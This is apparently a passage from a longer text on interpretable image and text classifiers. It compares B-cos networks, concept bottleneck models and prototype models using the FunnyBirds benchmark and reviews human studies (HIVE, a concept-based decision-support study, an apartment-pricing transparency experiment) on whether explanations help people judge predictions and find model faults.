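A designer could replace the layers after FaCT's autoencoder with a decision tree that tests concept activations. The user would see a path of tests, each with a map whose pixel contributions add up exactly to the tested value. The thresholds and the path would also be exact, but people would still have to name the concepts.

Such a model would probably be less accurate, judging by the tree that scored ten points below Entropy-Net on the birds. It would also struggle to explain predictions that depend on a concept being absent. If a bird has no black cap, that concept's activation should be zero, and the ReLU then sets every pixel's contribution to zero. The yellow warbler's path in the earlier tree consisted only of "no black cap", so its explanation would be a single blank map.

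## How do the designs compare under the same tests, and do they help people?

Papers that introduce an interpretable model usually compare it with similar models, using measures that suit its kind of explanation. This makes it hard to compare a B-cos map with a list of concepts. Some researchers have built automatic tests that work for several kinds of explanation, and others have measured how well people make decisions when given explanations. B-cos networks did well in one of the automatic tests, though hardly better than a good post-hoc method applied to the same type of network. Concept bottleneck models helped people somewhat, but seldom more than a prediction alone did.

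### Artificial birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) created *FunnyBirds*, a set of 50 species of computer-drawn birds for testing explanations. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. A program renders every image, so the researchers can remove a beak and measure how far a model's score for the species falls.

Removing a beak from a real photograph would produce an image unlike the training data. Sundararajan and his co-authors raised this objection to such tests. Hesse and colleagues avoid the problem by also removing parts from half of their training images. If the remaining parts fit several species, all of them count as correct.

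To compare different kinds of explanation, they convert each one into a number per body part. For a heatmap, this is the sum of the pixel contributions on that part. For a prototype network, it comes from the similarity scores and weights of the matching image regions. The three main scores run from 0 to 1:

- **Completeness** measures whether the explanation marks the parts that matter and leaves out the others. Keeping only the marked parts should preserve the prediction, and removing them should change it.
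- **Correctness** measures whether the explanation ranks the parts in the right order. The true order comes from removing each part in turn and recording the drop in the logit.
- **Contrastivity** measures whether explanations for different species highlight different parts. The researchers pick two other species that each share two parts with the bird in the picture, and check that each explanation favours the right pair.

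Correctness is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\rho$, where $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the explanation and the measured drops. Suppose an explanation ranks the beak first and the wings second, but removing the wings causes a larger drop. If the other three parts are in the right order, $\rho$ is 0.9 and the score is 0.95. A random order scores 0.5 on average, and a reversed one scores 0.

### B-cos maps and their rivals on FunnyBirds

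The results are from 2023 and cover the first version of B-cos networks. BagNet, which did best, is another interpretable design. It scores small patches of the image separately and adds up the scores, so its heatmap shows how much each patch contributed.

| Explanation and network | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM, VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
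| Chefer's method, vision transformer | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| B-cos, ResNet-50 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Hesse and colleagues report that the B-cos network outperformed competing methods on the same type of network. But it led Integrated Gradients by only 0.01, and retraining a network could alone change the mean by up to 0.04. The B-cos map ranked the parts better but was worse at telling species apart. The B-cos network was also less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 (96% versus 100%) and more sensitive to background objects.

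This gap is much smaller than in the grid pointing game, where the B-cos map scored more than three times as high as Integrated Gradients on an ordinary ResNet-50. One likely reason is that FunnyBirds adds positive and negative contributions within each part, which lets noise cancel out, while the pointing game counts only positive contributions. When the researchers ignored the signs of the contributions in FunnyBirds, the contrastivity of Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 fell from 0.98 to 0.86.

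Correctness was a weak point for every method. B-cos scored 0.69, which means an average rank correlation of only 0.38, although its contributions add up exactly to the logit. This can happen because removing a part also changes the cosines, so the logit may not fall by exactly that part's contribution. A test based on removing parts penalises this difference. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes each part acts on its own, which may not be true of real networks.

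ProtoPNet's score of 0.24 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.5, so its explanations tended to rank the parts in the wrong order. This may be because its "this looks like that" matches often didn't show which part mattered. Of 1,000 matches examined, only 510 linked an image region to a prototype showing the same body part. About a quarter of the regions contained no part of the bird, and 18.5% contained four or five parts.

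FunnyBirds did not include a concept bottleneck model, an ordinary decision tree, a SENN or a model trained with DEAL, so it can't rank them against B-cos networks or each other. Norrenbrock and colleagues compared a concept bottleneck model with SENN's successors on accuracy and on how well features matched human labels, but did not test whether the explanations were faithful. A concept bottleneck model would suit the FunnyBirds test, because a researcher could remove the bird's tail and check that the score for "red beak" stays the same.

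### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

An explanation that does well in an automatic test may still be of little use to a person. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of explanation on 950 online workers, with 50 in each of 19 studies. Most of the workers knew little about machine learning. The methods were Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, the tree that checks whether an image contains parts resembling learned examples.

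In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they used only the explanations to pick the correct one of four possible predictions. The researchers hid the class names so that participants could not rely on knowing the birds. The table shows the results on CUB in percent. The last column covers only birds that the model classified correctly, and guessing would score 25%.

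| Explanation | Accepted correct predictions | Accepted wrong predictions | Picked the right one of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |

With every method, participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, since an explanation seems to make people believe a prediction whether or not it is right. The study had no group without explanations, so we can't tell how much of this trust the explanations caused. But the explanations were poor at exposing mistakes. When the model was wrong and the correct species was among the four options, participants found it 26% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32% with BagNet.

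BagNet's results are the most informative about faithfulness because its prediction is the class whose heatmap has the highest total. A person who could read the maps perfectly would always know what the network had predicted. Participants identified the predicted class in 50% of cases when the prediction was correct and in 30% when it was wrong, because the maps for the leading classes looked too similar. BagNet had the best scores on FunnyBirds, but when the model was right, people did better with Grad-CAM's coarse heatmaps on both CUB and ImageNet.

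For ProtoTree, a prototype model, people's ratings of how similar two image parts looked were almost unrelated to the model's own similarity scores, with a correlation of 0.06. Participants could follow a simple decision tree, answering 86.5% of questions about one correctly. But ProtoTree's tree had 511 decision nodes, which overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so the study showed participants the path already taken and let them decide only the last two steps.

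*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE*'s treatment of prototype models, arguing that people give unreliable answers when asked to rate vague qualities on a fine scale. It also objects that *HIVE* separates the prototypes by class and hides their activation values, which is not how many of these models reach a decision. These objections are a good reason to be cautious about the similarity ratings and ProtoPNet's exact score. They matter less for BagNet's low scores, because BagNet has no prototypes and each choice in that task was either right or wrong.

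Participants still wanted explanations. They said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were, on average, 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. People may therefore give up accuracy for explanations that don't help them find errors.

### Concept bottleneck models as decision aids

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested concept bottleneck models, which *HIVE* did not, in two studies with 705 participants. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent or legitimate. In the second, 342 people told apart two similar birds, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow. The researchers expected the emails to be familiar but their concepts, such as "time pressure", to be open to interpretation. The sparrows were unfamiliar,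 but anyone could look for a "striped chest".

Each model used six concepts. Every participant classified ten items without being told whether the answers were right. The model was correct on eight of the ten (80%). The researchers assigned each participant to one of four levels of support, and the table shows the percentage of items participants classified correctly.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
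|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Predicted label only | 81 | 79 |
| Label and detected concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and concepts that the user can change | 83 | 83 |

All three kinds of support helped with the emails, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. With the sparrows, people who saw concepts did significantly better than people without support, while people who saw only the label did not. The difference between seeing concepts and seeing only the label was again not significant. The clearest sign that concepts helped people judge when to rely on the model came from emails it had misclassified. People who saw the concepts but couldn't change them got 68% of these right, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

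The combined accuracy of 82% to 83% was also barely above the model's own 80%, so a person who always accepted the model's answer would have done almost as well.

Participants who could change concept values mostly changed those that appeared wrong. On the sparrows, they changed 33% of the values that disagreed with the dataset's labels and 5% of those that agreed. On the emails, they changed 22% and 9%. Even on the sparrows, whose concepts were easier, they left about two thirds of the apparent errors unchanged. About a third of these participants never changed anything.

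Bogani and colleagues then excluded the people who had never changed a concept. The remaining group reached 86% on the sparrows, and its lead over the group that saw only labels was barely significant ($p = 0.049$). This is weak evidence that the interaction itself helped, because the people who changed concepts may have been more motivated. The researchers argue that motivation is unlikely to be the full explanation, since the same exclusion made no comparable difference with the emails. But effort may matter more when the task is unfamiliar.

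The sparrow study also lost 38% of its participants, mostly because they failed attention checks, and the group without support lost the most. The people left in that group were probably unusually attentive, so the study may understate the benefit of support.

Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly between the kinds of support. However, people who had changed concepts agreed less than people who saw only labels that the system could outperform a novice. Seeing the model's concept errors may have given them a more realistic view of it, since it was wrong on one item in five.

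Earlier experiments were much smaller. According to Bogani and colleagues, a 2025 study by Furby and others found some evidence that changing concepts helps, particularly when the model is not very accurate. The first part of the study used the card game Blackjack and had only 13 lay participants per condition. The second part, with people with dermatology expertise, had no group working without support.

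### When the name and the detector disagree

A concept's name helps only if the model detects what the name leads people to expect. In the email study, the model's detector for "attachment interaction" found just 7% of the test emails labelled as asking the reader to open an attachment. The detector for "reply request" found 24% of the emails with that label. Yet the model classified 92.3% of the emails correctly. A participant who saw a grey box beside "attachment interaction" could easily have concluded that the email didn't ask the reader to open an attachment.

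The researchers had also renamed the concepts to make them easier to understand, so "curiosity" became "update notification" and "neutral" became "operational tone". For the sparrows, the training label behind "crested head" was apparently "brown crown", and the one behind "warm-colored eyebrow" was apparently "buff nape", although the nape is the back of the neck. A clearer name doesn't make an explanation more faithful if the detector still responds to the old property.

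Even people don't always agree on what a concept means. Two of the researchers labelled the test items by hand using the same definitions, and they agreed on 90% of the sparrow concepts but only 74% of the email concepts. With that much disagreement over the email concepts, a user can't reliably tell a model's error from a difference of opinion.

The screen also simplified the model's explanation. Participants saw each concept only as present or absent, but the concept bottleneck model calculated the label from finer scores, so the instructions warned that the same combination of boxes could lead to different labels.

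An exploratory analysis suggests that concept errors can make people reject correct labels. When the model labelled a sparrow correctly, people who could not change the model's concepts tended to follow the label less often as the number of concept errors rose. This tendency did not appear among people who could change the concepts. The difference between the groups was barely significant, and neither trend was significant on its own, so the finding needs to be tested in a larger study.

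### Too much to read

A fully transparent model shows people more than the six boxes in the sparrow study, and the extra information can get in the way. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on this with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight. All versions made the same predictions on the apartments used to compare them, so only the presentation differed.

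People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people shown the eight-feature model as a black box followed that model's. Following the model would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than they were. In the first experiment, they also reported slightly more confidence in the two-feature model but acted no differently.

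The most surprising result concerned an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added \$350,000 per bathroom, so it priced this apartment \$700,000 higher than an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. People who saw the coefficients had the information to spot the mistake, but in the first two experiments they corrected the price less than those who saw a black box.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from noticing that the apartment was odd. In their fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message pointing out its unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Transparency again made people worse at correcting the model when they didn't see the message, but the difference disappeared when they did. There was also no difference in the third experiment, in which participants wrote down their own estimate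 before seeing the model.

These results support the idea of information overload, although the experiments did not measure attention directly. They also suggest remedies, such as warning users about unusual cases and asking for their own judgement first. The finding applies most directly to models with visible weights, including the last layer of a linear concept bottleneck model. It may not apply to a short path through a decision tree, and the researchers include trees and expert users among the cases to test in future work.

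Each of these obstacles can arise even when an explanation is perfectly faithful. The apartment model's coefficients were its entire computation, and BagNet's heatmaps determined its predictions. A faithful explanation can help people find a mistake only if they notice the relevant part, understand it and know enough about the subject to see that it is wrong.

### Ratings of B-cos explanations

The evidence from people on B-cos networks consists of ratings. In *B-cos LM*, five students of computer science or computational linguistics rated explanations for 50 short texts, half from a hate-speech dataset and half from news. For each text, they saw the B-cos explanation and three post-hoc explanations of an ordinary BERT model in random order. They rated how easy each explanation was to understand and how well it matched human reasoning, on scales from 1 to 5. The B-cos explanations scored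 significantly higher on both.

This shows that people liked the explanations, but not that the explanations would help them make better decisions. The instructions reserved the top rating for explanations that highlighted only the most relevant words. The raters couldn't know which words were relevant to the model, so they could judge only which words seemed relevant to them. Jacovi and Goldberg call this plausibility. The study also used only texts on which both models predicted the same label, and it didn't ask anyone to find an error.

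The ratings that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues collected for FaCT, which adds concepts to a B-cos network, have a similar limit. They show that a faithful map can help people recognise a concept, but recognising a concept is only a first step towards judging a prediction that depends on it. One early concept responded to upward-facing curves, and its average rating rose by 2.5 points on the five-point scale when people saw maps beside the example images. This was one of the four largest gains.

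### The case for auditing and debugging

A defender of interpretable models could reply that these experiments test the wrong use. Participants in *HIVE* spent between 7 and 14 minutes on average, and most of the decisions in these studies concerned one email, bird or apartment at a time. An engineer or regulator may spend days examining a single model for faults that affect many cases. Overload matters less in that work, and finding even one such fault can be very valuable.

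In the apartment study, the coefficients that distracted participants also helped the researchers predict where the model would fail. The researchers knew from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the apartments it would misprice. They say that such an analysis would have been harder with a black box. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also note that policymakers may demand transparency to make sure that a judicial model does not use race or a substitute for it.

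The evidence for B-cos networks is more mixed. *B-cos LM* examined texts containing the word "black" in hate-speech test data, where 49% of them had a positive label. An ordinary BERT model classified 53% of these texts as positive, while a B-cos version classified 57% as positive with $B = 1.5$ and 74% with $B = 2.5$, so converting the model strengthened a harmful association. The paper argues that B-cos explanations make such a fault easier to identify, which is reasonable because a map can show how much the word contributed to a particular prediction. But the researchers measured the fault by counting predictions, which works equally well for a black box.

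FaCT's explanation of the basketball photograph is another case where concepts made a mistake easier to understand than the original maps did. As in the other examples, the model's own developers found the fault, and no comparison group looked for it by other means. A stronger test would be to plant a known fault in a model, give one group of auditors the model's explanations and another group only its predictions, and count how many in each group find the fault.
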